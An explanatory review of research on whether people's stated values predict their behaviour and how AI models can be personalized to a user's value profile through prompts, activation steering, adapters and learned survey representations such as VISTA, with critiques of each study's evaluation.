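In the Polish study, the stimulation score had a reliability of .69. If reports of a single act had a reliability of .6, correcting for measurement error would raise the correlation between stimulation and trying something completely new from .17 to .26, and the correlation between personal security and retirement planning from .07 to .13. Measurement error therefore lowers these correlations, but they remain weak after the correction.

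Measurement error also doesn't explain why some values predict behaviour better than others. Self-direction in thought had one of the least reliable scores in the study (.59) and one of the strongest links to behaviour, while both kinds of benevolence had reliabilities above .75 and no clear link. Van den Berg and colleagues measured care and fairness with a reliability of .88, and their effects were still close to zero. Correcting for measurement error helps researchers estimate how strongly a value itself relates to behaviour, but an assistant has only the observed score, so the uncorrected correlation limits how well it can predict behaviour.

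These explanations all imply that values matter more than the correlations suggest, but shared self-image would mean that they matter less. Van den Berg and colleagues point out that many studies measure behaviour with broad statements such as "I try to help others". Someone who thinks of herself as kind will agree with that statement and also rate benevolence highly, even if she seldom helps anyone. The correlation is then between two parts of people's self-image. The Dutch and Polish studies reduced this problem by asking about specific acts, and they found mostly weak links. Self-image may therefore explain some of the stronger results elsewhere, although specific acts also depend more on circumstances, which would weaken the links too.

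### People who care most about a value

Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, argue that a single correlation understates how well values predict behaviour for the people who hold them most strongly. Using quantile correlations in a large and varied sample, they found that a value's relation to behaviour was stronger among people who considered it more important. The same method also showed greater stability among people's most important values.

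This is plausible. Someone for whom tradition is central may arrange her week around religious services and family meals. For someone who cares little about tradition, the difference between rating it 1 and rating it 2 hardly matters, and whether she attends a service depends on other things, such as a cousin's wedding. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern for behaviour that people can't freely choose, such as the share of their spending that goes on clothing and footwear, so it isn't limited to behaviours that researchers had selected to express a value.

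Lee and colleagues' result is compatible with the claim that norms weaken the link between values and behaviour for values that most people find important. That claim compares different values, such as benevolence and stimulation, whereas Lee and colleagues compare people who differ in how much they care about the same value. Benevolence could have a weak link to behaviour overall and a somewhat stronger one among the people who care most about it.

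This strengthens the case for relying mainly on a user's unusually high scores. If the woman rates stimulation far higher than most people do, the table's odds for a correlation of .3 are probably too pessimistic for her.

However, Lee and colleagues relied on self-reported behaviour, so the same pattern could appear if people's self-image shaped both their stated values and their reports of what they do. People who see tradition as central to who they are have the strongest motive to remember, or imagine, that they behave traditionally. Spending on clothes is a somewhat better test because people are less likely to see it as proof of their character, but it is still self-reported. Bank records or reports from colleagues would be much stronger evidence.

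### Ideals that people fail to act on

A weak link between values and behaviour counts against the questionnaire if the assistant needs to predict what a user will do, for example to suggest a holiday she will book. Her past bookings would probably be a better guide for that. But people often ask for advice because they are not living as they want to. A user who puts caring for her family first but has not called her mother for two months may want help with that, and an assistant that learned only from her behaviour would treat family as unimportant to her.

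There are several reasons a person might score high on a value such as caring for family but rarely appear to act on it. She may have exaggerated how much she cares, she may care a great deal but work night shifts, or she may show it in ways the assistant doesn't know about, such as paying her mother's rent. The data look the same in each case, but only in the second is she failing to meet an ideal she holds.

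One way to test whether people sincerely hold the values they report is to see whether they act on them more when reminded of them. Nezlek describes an experiment by Tao and Au in which 257 students divided rewards between themselves and others. Their choices were more closely related to their values when the researchers had first prompted them to think about values or about themselves. Sagiv and colleagues also drew attention to values in a charity game with 81 students, and concluded that values influenced how much the students gave. If people had only been flattering themselves on the questionnaire, a reminder should have made little difference, unless it also made them want to look consistent.

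These experiments are small, and many similar priming results in psychology have failed to replicate. Still, they suggest that some of the gap arises at the first of the four stages, when people don't notice that a value is at stake. An assistant could help by, for example, pointing out to the woman that the new job would mean moving away from her parents, whom she had said she wanted to see more often. Her value score could then be useful even though, without such reminders, it had never predicted her behaviour.

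Accepting that a score may reflect an ideal the user doesn't live up to removes an important check on the questionnaire. If a high score counts as correct when the user acts on it and as an ideal when she doesn't, no behaviour could show that the score is wrong. A developer would need other evidence, such as which responses users prefer when they compare several. Whether an assistant should then follow a user's ideals or her habits is a question about the assistant's authority.

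The easiest evidence to collect is the user's own view of the gap between her values and her behaviour. For each of her highest values, the assistant could ask whether she acts on it as much as she would like. Someone who puts caring first and is content with how often she sees her family needs no encouragement to call them. Someone with the same score who answers "far too little" might welcome a reminder, or help finding a job without night shifts. The PVQ gives both users the same profile because it has no question about whether they wish they were more like the people it describes.

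## Steering a language model with a questionnaire profile

A value profile is a list of 19 numbers, which an assistant has to turn into advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh built a system that picks two values that are relevant to the question and important to the user, then steers the language model's answer towards them.

Their profiles come from a nationally representative sample of 959 people in the United States who filled in the 57-item PVQ. Many profiles were alike, so the researchers tested the system on 152 that differed as much as possible. For each of the 19 values, they chose eight people whose highest score was on that value. People who put power first are therefore as common in the test as people who put caring first, which is far from true of the population. Choosing unusual profiles also tends to favor people whose scores are unusual partly because of measurement error.

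### Choosing two values

A language model prompted as a classifier reads the question and gives each value a relevance score r of 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies this by the user's centered score u:

s = u × r

The system steers towards the two values with the highest s. When no value is relevant, as with a request to convert miles into kilometres, it doesn't steer. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used only two values partly because steering towards more diluted the effect of each and risked making the text less coherent.

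In one of their examples, a user can take a fully funded six-month residency to produce a series on street vendors. But the user also coordinates medication deliveries for three older neighbours and helps a sister with newborn twins. The researchers give this user's priorities only in broad bands, so the numbers here are illustrative ones that fit those bands:

| Value | Centered score | Relevance | Product |
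|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 1.3 | 1 | 1.30 |
| Self-direction in action | 1.2 | 1 | 1.20 |
| Dependability | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Power over resources | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Caring | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

The targets are achievement and self-direction, as in the published example. The model recommended staying at home when it had no profile, but it recommended the residency when steered toward the user's values with any of the methods the researchers used.

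Measurement error can change which values the system targets. Suppose the table shows the user's true scores and the questionnaire measures each with an independent error of 0.53 points, typical for a value with a reliability of .65. The system would then pick the right pair only about 55% of the time. In about 30% of cases it would pick dependability as one of the two, and the assistant would probably give the neighbours much more weight. This user has quite pronounced priorities, so the choice would be even less reliable for many other users.

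The formula also fails when a user scores below their own average on every relevant value. Their products are then negative, so the irrelevant values, whose products are 0, rank higher. Applied literally, the formula could steer an answer about a job towards protecting nature. The procedure in the appendix avoids this by taking targets only from the values relevant to the scenario.

That restriction doesn't solve everything. Suppose a man scores −0.4 on personal security and −0.5 on stimulation, both fully relevant, and −0.6 on self-direction, which is only half relevant. Multiplying each score by its relevance gives −0.4, −0.5 and −0.3, so the system picks self-direction and security. Self-direction ranks first because halving a negative score raises it, even though he cares about it least and it is the least relevant of the three. The prompt then describes self-direction and security as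 things he "STRONGLY values".

Such cases may not be rare. People on average rate power and tradition below their other values, so a question about taking over the family firm, which involves both, could easily produce one. A developer could fix the ranking by using relevance only to select values, then ordering them by the user's scores. The prompt should also state how strong each priority is.

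The rule does little to help people who are torn between values. In the simplified four-value example, the woman with the job offer had centered scores of 0.67 for self-direction, 0.33 for personal security and 0 for stimulation. If all three are fully relevant, the targets are self-direction and security, which conflict here. The model's only information would be that she strongly values both. Stimulation falls short of being a target by a third of a point, which is equivalent to one step on one item.

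### Prompts, activations and adapters

The simplest method changes only the system prompt, the instructions a model receives along with the user's question. In every version of the experiment, these instructions require a clear recommendation in two to four sentences. The targeted prompt adds the names and definitions of the two target values. It also lists up to two lower priorities, which are other relevant values on which the user scored below their own average. For comparison, a full-profile prompt sorts all 19 values into five bands, from strong to much lower priority, and the model must infer which ones matter.

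Poole and Jahanbakhsh kept the targeted prompt short because irrelevant preferences seem to distract models. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models choose which of two responses suited a user. The best models were right less than 75% of the time when they saw the user's full profile, but more than 99% when they saw only the relevant preferences. Part of that gap comes from the study's design, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly with the relevant preferences alone. Their full profiles also contained about 200 statements, so a profile of 19 values should be much less distracting.

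Activation steering changes a language model's internal state while it writes. Each layer of the model represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. To find out how a value appears in these numbers, Poole and Jahanbakhsh assembled about 137 pairs of short answers per value, with one answer in each pair expressing the value and the other not. They ran the model on both answers and recorded how the activations differed. The main direction of these differences is the steering vector for that value.

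Researchers can check what a vector contains by finding the words it makes more likely. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025), a vector for achievement made "perseverance" and "persistence" more likely, and one for hedonism did the same for "indulge" and "treats".

While the model writes its answer, the system adds the vectors for the two targets to the activations h:

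h ← h + α(v₁ + v₂)

α sets the steering strength, and each vector acts on six of the model's middle layers. The researchers tried several strengths and layers on separate scenarios and kept the combination that best balanced expressing values with sound reasoning.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that conflicting values may partly cancel out in this sum. If two vectors have equal length and point partly in opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.5, each loses half its intended effect. For someone torn between two values, as the woman is, this could leave the answer close to the model's default.

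A vector can also affect values that nobody chose to change. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, computed vectors for 20 values with several methods. With methods based on differences in activations, steering towards one value also tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposed ones, as Schwartz's circle predicts. Poole and Jahanbakhsh rely on this effect to adjust many values with two vectors, but it is a drawback for someone who values security but not tradition.

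The spillover may be weaker in assistants, which are normally models trained to follow instructions. Abootorabi and colleagues found that the similarities between vectors matched the circle with a correlation of up to .51 in a base model, but only .33 in the version trained to follow instructions.

The third method trains an adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights. Weights are large tables of numbers that determine how the model processes text. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original table W unchanged and adds a correction:

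W′ = W + c × BA

B and A are two thin tables whose product has the same dimensions as W, and c is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used a width of 16, at which B and A together contain about 131,000 numbers.

The researchers trained one adapter per value by direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to make the one expressing the value more likely relative to the other. Adapters trained on short answers gave advice too brief to deal with the trade-offs, so they had GPT-4o expand the examples. The system combines the adapters for a user's two target values. Because everyone shares the same 19 adapters, a new user requires no training, but this shared mapping depends on scores being comparable across users.

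### How well the responses match the profile

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested the system on scenarios in which values conflict. They used language models to write first-person scenarios for 132 pairs of values from different higher-order groups, and other models to check that both sides were defensible. Most of the resulting 1,501 scenarios supplied training examples, and 132 served as the final test. Each personalized method generated a response to every test scenario for each of the 152 profiles, for a total of 20,064 responses per method.

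These scenarios are probably more evenly balanced than most real requests. In the WildChat sample, 92 requests (less than 1%) asked for personal advice, and 23 of those (25%) involved a value conflict.

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how strongly each response expressed each value, from 1 to 6. The main measure is the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's scores, calculated only over the values relevant to the scenario. With five relevant values, for example, a response scores .5 if it emphasizes the user's highest-ranked value most, then their third, fifth, second and fourth. A separate judge rated the logic of each response from 1 to 5.

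| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: match | Llama 3.1 8B: logic | Qwen3 8B: match | Qwen3 8B: logic | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | .13 | 4.00 | .10 | 4.07 | .06 |
| Demographics | .13 | 3.95 | .08 | 4.01 | .07 |
| Full-profile prompt | .29 | 3.64 | .40 | 2.90 | .21 |
| Targeted prompt | .37 | 3.81 | .54 | 3.49 | .35 |
| Activation steering | .34 | 3.46 | .34 | 3.24 | – |
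| Activation steering + targeted prompt | .48 | 3.16 | .54 | 2.74 | – |
| Adapters | .38 | 3.70 | .25 | 3.98 | – |
| Adapters + targeted prompt | .52 | 3.41 | .59 | 3.30 | – |

The targeted prompt beat the full profile on all three models. Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute this to selecting the values relevant to each question and contrasting high priorities with low ones. The contrast seems to account for most of the improvement. When they removed the list of lower priorities in a smaller run, the match on Llama fell from .36 to .30, about the level of the full-profile prompt.

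A second measure, which compares the user's top relevant value with the value the response expresses most, had a similar result. On a scale from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match, the average was .35 with the targeted prompt, .34 with the full profile, and .22 for the base model. So the targeted prompt is hardly better than the full profile at making the model put the user's top value first. Its main advantage is probably that the model stops emphasizing values the user cares less about.

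The benefit of changing the model's internals depends on the model. On Llama, adding adapters to the targeted prompt raised the match from .37 to .52. On Qwen, the prompt alone reached .54, and adding adapters raised this to .59. Activation steering added almost nothing on Qwen and reduced the logic score by 0.75 points, but the researchers tuned it less carefully for that model, so a better setting might exist. A developer whose model follows instructions well should still start with the prompt, which is also the only one of the three methods that works without access to the model's internals.

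*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) also found that prompting works better for complex instructions. It trained a simple form of activation steering to imitate the effect of prompts, and this method compared favourably with prompting for giving a model a persona. Advice that has to balance several priorities in a particular situation is probably closer to following complex instructions than to adopting a persona.

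The residency example shows the fall in logical quality. The response from activation steering and the targeted prompt first warns that the user might lose "immediate recognition and growth" through the residency if they keep to local stories. It then suggests that staying with the residency could mean missing something more important, and finally recommends taking it. It never mentions the neighbours or the twins. The user had written that they did not want to treat their community as a stepping stone, which is better evidence of their priorities in this decision than a general achievement score.

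In a validation study, 52 people rated 299 of the responses for logic and scored them higher than the judge did. They gave the base model 4.10, the targeted prompt 4.04 and adapters with the prompt 3.88, compared with the judge's 3.97, 3.88 and 3.41. But people agreed with each other very little, with a weighted kappa of .10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with the judge was .21. They also did not rate activation steering, which had the lowest logic scores, so the study doesn't show whether they would have scored it higher too.

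All these tests used single questions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that nearly all evaluations of steering do the same. The woman with the job offer would probably reply to the first answer, and her reply might show that the assistant had picked the wrong values.

### Power, achievement and security

The responses matched some users' profiles much better than others'. These are the results on Llama for users with different highest values:

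| User's highest value | Base model | Targeted prompt | Adapters + targeted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over people | −.04 | .23 | .41 |
| Power over resources | −.04 | .26 | .48 |
| Achievement | .11 | .29 | .43 |
| Personal security | .04 | .26 | .42 |
| Stimulation | .11 | .41 | .57 |
| Caring | .20 | .44 | .57 |
| Protection of nature | .24 | .47 | .61 |

Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that self-enhancement values are the hardest to steer towards, and suspect that the model's cautious, prosocial tendencies interfere. The low final figures for these values only partly support that conclusion. Users whose top value was power over resources gained .52 with adapters and the prompt, more than the .37 gained by those whose top value was caring. The power group still finished lower because the base model's advice suited them so badly to begin with. Achievement is a better example of a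 value that is hard to steer towards, with a gain of .32.

Each row represents only eight people, so small differences between rows mean little. The broader gap between social and personal values is more convincing because it also appears with Qwen and Gemini. Personal security has a low figure, unlike other cautious values, and this matters for anyone who wants advice about a safe job.

Responses steered towards personal values also received lower logic scores, as low as 2.78 for activation steering with the targeted prompt. Poole and Jahanbakhsh think the judge partly penalizes the values themselves. They point out that the gap exists even with the prompt alone (3.68 for personal values, 3.86 for social ones), which they say changes only what the model emphasizes. But emphasis can affect logic, because an answer that concentrates on the user's career may leave out the older neighbours'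 medication, and a fair judge should mark it down for that.

### What the ratings show

The results depend on whether GPT-4o-mini can identify the values a response expresses. In a second validation study, 51 people rated 510 responses on the same six-point scale, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o-mini's at .48. This figure may overstate how well GPT-4o-mini orders the relevant values, which the main measure requires. Half of the ratings concerned values that the classifier marked as irrelevant to the scenario, and telling relevant values from irrelevant ones is easier than ordering the relevant ones.

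People saw a much smaller effect than the rank correlations might suggest:

| Values | Base model | Targeted prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two targets | 4.44 | 4.62 | +0.19 |
| Other relevant values | 3.99 | 4.00 | +0.01 |
| Irrelevant values | 3.23 | 3.24 | 0.00 |

The rise for the targets is unlikely to be pure chance (p = .031), and encouragingly, nothing else changed. But the rise was only 0.19 points on a six-point scale, partly because people already saw the targets quite clearly in the base model's advice. Readers might notice a bigger difference with adapters, which affected the automatic ratings more, but the study did not include them.

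Using a single rater also assumes that everyone finds the same values in a text. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, had 1,079 people rate the values expressed in social media posts. Two people's ratings of the same post had an average rank correlation of only .20. An unmodified GPT-4o agreed with people less, at .17, and surpassed the agreement between people only after fine-tuning on human ratings. These figures are not directly comparable with the .48, because they concern the order of all 19 values within one post, and many posts expressed hardly any of them.

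Some of the disagreement was systematic. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, personal security, stimulation and both kinds of power, how much people cared about a value predicted whether they would see it in a post. Two users could therefore read the same advice and disagree about whether it offers security. The relevance classifier does not account for these differences, since it interprets a question the same way for every user. Epstein and colleagues raised agreement to .33 by adjusting the ratings based on each person's answers to 25 calibration questions. A developer could do something similar, but it would make the questionnaire longer.

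Better ratings would still not show whether the profile is right, because the evaluation compares each response with the same questionnaire profile that the system took as input. If Poole and Jahanbakhsh had replaced every respondent's profile with a stranger's, in both the input and the evaluation, the value-steered responses would have matched just as well. Errors in the answers, biased translations and values that a user has since abandoned therefore do not affect this measure. The results show that a language model can express a given profile to some extent, which is necessary for the proposal, but they do not show whether the user gets better advice.

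The researchers did not ask users whether a response reflected their values. They argue that such a judgement would mix value alignment with other qualities that personalization may change. This concern is reasonable, since someone might reject a response that fits their values because its reasoning is poor, or like one that fits badly because it is warm and well written.

But the argument only justifies measuring the expression of values separately, and doesn't show that users' own judgements are unnecessary. The participants in the second validation study had filled in the PVQ, and the researchers had used their profiles to select scenarios. The researchers could also have asked the participants which advice they found more useful, and the logic ratings could have helped to separate how well the advice fit their values from how good it was.

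Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, did ask people to choose. They gave 121 participants the 21-item PVQ and then eight dilemmas that each set two values against each other, including whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. For each dilemma, participants read replies from three AI advisors:

| Advisor's decision | Advisor's reasons | Share of choices |
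|---|---|---|
| Favoured by the participant's higher value | From the higher value | 31% |
| Favoured by the participant's higher value | From the lower value | 29% |
| The opposite decision | From the higher value | 40% |

Participants most often wanted to ask the advisor who used the participant's own values to argue for the opposite decision. For someone who puts security first, that advisor might argue that the residency would make her more secure in the long run. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative in terms they care about. The preference disappeared when participants chose advisors for new tasks without seeing the advisors' replies, so it may apply only to advice that people can read and reject.

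Scores from the 21-item version contain a lot of error, which is a weakness of this study and of any system built on them. The researchers must have misjudged some participants' higher value, and therefore which advisor matched them. The dilemmas were also hypothetical. Still, the result shows a gap in how Poole and Jahanbakhsh measure success. An answer that recommends the residency and one that recommends staying could be rated equally high for how strongly they express security, as long as both argue from it.

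## Inferring a user's values from a few survey answers

The PVQ scores each value from its own fixed set of items. A developer can instead train a model on thousands of completed surveys to learn which answers tend to go together. The model then summarizes a new person from whichever questions she answers. Researchers call this summary a learned representation, and it is usually a short list of numbers. Her view of religion, for example, can improve a guess about her view of immigration, even though psychologists didn't put those two questions on the same scale.

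### Early attempts with language models

Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, tested whether language models could already infer a person's values from their survey answers. They rewrote 253 questions from the World Values Survey as first-person statements. They then gave a model up to 200 statements that one respondent had endorsed and had it predict which statements the same person had chosen on 39 other questions.

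Across 800 people from around the world, GPT-4o predicted survey answers correctly 63.5% of the time when given 200 of the person's answers as statements, 60.3% when given only the person's demographics, and 54.8% when given no information about the person. Always picking the world's most common answer would have been right 65.0% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o with 200 answers.

The answers did contain useful information. Accuracy rose to 73.7% when Jiang and colleagues predicted a person's views by majority vote among the respondents with the most similar answers. A small language model trained on other people's surveys reached 74.7%. GPT-4o probably did worse mainly because it had to guess which opinions usually go together.

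The plain-language profiles that Sorensen and colleagues developed are another kind of learned representation. To check that the profiles were legible, the researchers had a language model match two profiles to two sets of predictions. It succeeded 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, so the predictions mostly followed from the profiles' text. A user could also edit a profile that misdescribed her. However, Sorensen and colleagues warn that several sets of values may explain the same ratings, so the model that writes the profile may choose one arbitrarily.

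### How VISTA represents a person

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, October 2026) replaces the prose with 32 numbers. The system learned from World Values Survey answers by people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The researchers kept 848 of the 5,652 respondents for the final test. They turned almost every question into a choice between two statements, such as "religion is important in my life" and its opposite.

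An encoder, a small neural network, reads the statements a person chose and estimates each of the 32 numbers, with a standard deviation that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. A second network, the decoder, uses the numbers z to give any statement x a score s(x, z). For a question with statements a and b, the predicted chance that the person chooses a is

P(a) = e^s(a, z) / (e^s(a, z) + e^s(b, z))

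If a scores one point higher than b, for example, the chance is 73%. The researchers trained both networks together to predict answers the encoder had not seen. The decoder works from the meaning of a statement, so it can also score statements not in the survey.

Such a model can fail by predicting the most common answers regardless of who the respondent is. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues paired each respondent with an artificial one who gives the opposite answer to every two-option question, and trained the encoder to assign the two opposite numbers.

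A third network converts the 32 estimates into a steering vector, which the system adds to the activations of Llama 3 8B. This network learns from whether the steered model picks the respondent's actual answers, so nobody has to define a list of values or write contrasting examples for them. The system needs no further training for a new user, whereas *Aplaud* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a small set of extra weights for every respondent, which takes a minute or two of computing for 20 to 40 answers.

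### How much it helps to know the person

Xu and colleagues compared each person's own representation with two controls, a population average and another respondent's representation. "Contested" questions are those on which the population is divided.

| Predictor | Questions | Own representation | Population average | Another person's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | All | 78.9% | 72.7% | 70.2% |
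| Encoder and decoder | Contested | 71.1% | 58.7% | 55.1% |
| Steered language model | All | 64.9% | 63.3% | 62.6% |
| Steered language model | Contested | 55.5% | 51.9% | 51.9% |

The headline gain of 8.7 points is the difference between 78.9% accuracy with the user's own representation and 70.2% with another person's. This comparison is a good check that the model uses information about the user, because everything else about the input stays the same. But it exaggerates the practical benefit, since wrong information lowers accuracy. If 70% of people answer yes to a question, always guessing yes is right 70% of the time, while copying a random stranger's answer is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). An assistant that knows nothing about a user would treat her as average, so the gain of 6.2 points over the population average is more relevant.

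Little of this gain carries over to the language model. Steering with the person's own representation improved its accuracy by only 1.6 points over the population average. About 73% of the withheld answers matched the most common answer, so always giving that answer would have beaten the steered model by about eight points. Putting all of a person's answers in the prompt did no better, at 62.3%. The 32 numbers evidently contain much more information than Llama 3 8B can use in this form.

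Stronger models seem to use survey answers better. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, whose revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5, predicted 1,052 Americans' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running study of attitudes in the US:

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer only | 59.3% |
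| Demographics | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The person's other survey answers and a two-hour interview | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

With survey answers alone, the model beat the baseline of always guessing the most common answer by ten points, whereas GPT-4o did worse than that baseline in Jiang and colleagues' test. The two surveys differ, so this is only a rough measure of progress. Decision trees, a much older technique, also beat the baseline, reaching 72.6% from demographics and survey answers, although they had the benefit of learning from other people's answers to the same question.

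The last row is a useful benchmark, but a model can exceed it. If a person gives her usual answer to a two-way question 90% of the time, two surveys of her will agree 82% of the time, but a model that always predicts her usual answer will be right 90% of the time. Xu and colleagues have no repeated answers from the same people, so it is unclear how much of VISTA's remaining 21% error comes from people's own inconsistency.

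Gains were much smaller on PrimeX, a survey of 858 Americans with 30 questions about their opinions on medicine, science and risk, and 18 about general beliefs, such as whether the world is safe or dangerous. When VISTA used the general beliefs to predict the opinions, its predictions were 2.0 points more accurate with a person's own representation than with another person's, and 1.8 points more accurate than with the average. For steering, the researchers reused the encoder from the World Values Survey but retrained the network that produces steering vectors on PrimeX answers. Both samples came partly or wholly from the United States, so this is a better test of new questions than of a new culture.

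On PrimeX, steering improved accuracy by 11.2 points when a person's answer differed from the most common one, but reduced it by 3.7 points when the two matched, a difference the averages don't show. Users with conventional opinions could therefore be better off without steering. When the model wrote its own text instead of choosing an answer, steering made it take the person's side only 1.2 points more often than using the population average did.

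### Choosing the next question

Few users would answer 130 questions before asking for advice. Survey researchers address this problem with computerized adaptive testing, which uses a person's earlier answers to choose the next question. Montgomery and Cutler (2013), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing for Public Opinion Surveys*, recommend it because asking everyone the same few questions from a long scale can sharply reduce precision. Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, used a language model to simulate a person's future answers and find the questions that would reduce uncertainty most. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, applied a similar idea to users' preferences.

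VISTA chooses the question that should tell it most about the answers it will later have to predict:

expected gain = H(target) − average of H(target | answer)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the average covers the possible answers, weighted by how likely they are. Suppose the system thinks a user is equally likely to support or oppose some policy, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. If either answer to a question about religion would shift the odds to 80:20, asking it reduces the uncertainty by 0.28 bits. If a question about trust in banks would shift the odds only to 55:45, the reduction is 0.007 bits, so the system asks about religion. VISTA estimates these gains from 64 plausible versions of the user, sampled according to the uncertainty in her representation. It stops when the largest gain available from the remaining questions falls below a set fraction of the largest gain at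 the start.

On the World Values Survey, one question produced 43.5% of the gain available from a person's full set of answers, and two produced 70.1%. VISTA asked an average of 8.1 of the 131 available questions (6%) and achieved 94% of the gain. A conventional adaptive test, which places everyone on a single scale, achieved less than half of it.

That 94% is a share of the steered language model's gain, not of the 8.7 points. VISTA's reported lead over the conventional test implies that the full gain was only about three points. The percentage is rough, because a related comparison, between stopping early and asking ten questions, had a 95% interval about one point wide. On PrimeX, VISTA again stopped after about eight questions but kept only 62.5% of the gain, close to the conventional test's 58.3%.

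If two questions provide most of the gain, the steered model must be relying on a few broad divisions between people. The main direction in VISTA's steering vectors for the World Values Survey runs from secular to religiously traditional views. Sorensen and colleagues found something similar in a US opinion survey. When they sorted people into eight groups, one shared profile per group predicted people's answers about as well as individual profiles did. Grouping people this way lost much more information about their moral judgements.

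This limits how much eight questions could help the woman with the job offer. VISTA selects questions that predict other survey answers, so her eight might well cover God and immigration without showing whether she would miss a secure income. A developer could instead make the system predict which advice users would prefer, but would first need to collect such preferences from many users.

### Values or answering habits

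All the World Values Survey results are about predicting a person's other answers to the same survey. The person's values would help predict those answers, but so would a habit of rating everything as important. The researchers split rating scales at the midpoint, so someone who always picks the upper end is counted as considering family, work and politics all important.

Neither control removes such habits. Suppose half of all respondents call 80% of topics important and the other half call 40% important, with the topics chosen at random. Guessing "important" every time is right 60% of the time. A model given only the respondent's type is right 70% of the time, and one given a random stranger's type is right 50% of the time. The first model therefore gains 10 points over the population average and 20 over a stranger's representation, even though it has no information about which topics anyone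 values.

VISTA must be learning more than answering habits, because its main direction combines support for religion with opposition to immigration and science, whereas a habit would push all answers the same way. How much of the gain comes from habits is still unknown. Some researchers use habits deliberately. For example, *SCBO* (2026), a method for predicting survey answers, prompts the model to use a person's earlier answers to calibrate their "values and response style". Accounting for response style makes sense when predicting survey answers, but it doesn't help decide whether someone should leave her job.

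Similar wording can also make answers predictable. *LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026) compared language models with a simple program that picks the answer that reads most like something the person has already said. The language models always did better in a survey about automated vehicles, but in one about light electric vehicles they had no clear advantage when they saw only a fifth of a person's answers. VISTA may benefit from similar questions too, although a simpler representation pooled from the text of the answers improved steering by only 0.6 points, compared with VISTA's 1.6.

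Part of the gain could come from distinguishing Britons from Americans, since both controls mix the two countries. A difference in how the two countries use a rating scale would bias a comparison of PVQ scores, but here it would make predictions more accurate.

The most direct check on what VISTA's main direction means comes from British respondents who also completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The direction correlated at .49 with how much they valued loyalty, authority and purity, which is reasonable evidence that it reflects moral outlook, although about three quarters of the variance remains unexplained. Xu and colleagues also report a correlation of .73 between the steered model's predictions and people's withheld answers, but those answers come from the same survey, so this is not an independent check.

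Predicting something other than survey answers would provide better evidence. Park, Zou and colleagues tried this with games in which people divided or invested real money. Adding survey answers and interviews did not improve predictions over demographics alone, and no prompted model did better than guessing the average choice for everyone. This may be partly because the model's predictions overstated how much people would maximize their earnings.

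### Compared with a questionnaire score

A learned representation can use incomplete answers and provide an uncertainty estimate for each user, whereas the standard error of a PVQ score is normally an average for a whole sample. VISTA uses that uncertainty to choose questions but not to steer. Two users with the same 32 estimates get the same steering vector, even if one answered three questions and the other 130. Xu and colleagues suggest steering less strongly when uncertainty is high.

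A developer can ask fewer questions without using a learned representation. *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)*, based on 2016 work by Sandy, Gosling and colleagues, offers 10- and 20-item versions of the PVQ, tested on 29,143 people. The short versions reproduced the longer questionnaire's correlations with other variables. This tests their suitability for group research, but a single item per value is a weak basis for advising one person. A developer could also select PVQ items adaptively, asking more about the values on which a user's answers are unclear, and still report scores on named values.

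A representation like VISTA's describes a user with 32 unlabelled numbers, which she can't check or dispute as she could a named score, such as one for security. What each number means may also change whenever the developer retrains the encoder, so storing her original answers is safer. After only eight questions, the system infers the rest of her views from those of people who answered similarly. It would probably classify a religious woman who favours open borders as an opponent of immigration until it asked her about the issue.

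## Whether stated values predict which AI responses people prefer

Predicting a user's survey answers helps an assistant only if those answers are related to the responses the user wants. To test this, researchers need data from people who state their priorities and then compare real AI responses. The best-known dataset of this kind is PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues collected in late 2023 from 1,500 people across 75 countries.

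### What PRISM recorded

Participants first completed a survey, using sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how important it was that an AI model's responses be factual, helpful, well written, safe, creative, open to several viewpoints, and in line with their own values or culture. They also described in their own words their personal values and how they wanted an AI to behave.

Participants then held up to seven conversations with AI models, some on any topic they liked, some about their values and some about a controversial issue. Up to four models replied to the opening message of each conversation. The participant rated each reply on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect", which the software converted to a score from 1 to 100, and continued the conversation with the model they rated highest. At the end, participants rated the reply they had chosen on the same attributes as in the survey and said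 how much each attribute had mattered to their choice.

All the replies in a conversation answer the same message from the same person, so differences between their ratings cannot come from the topic or from that person's general tendency to rate high or low.

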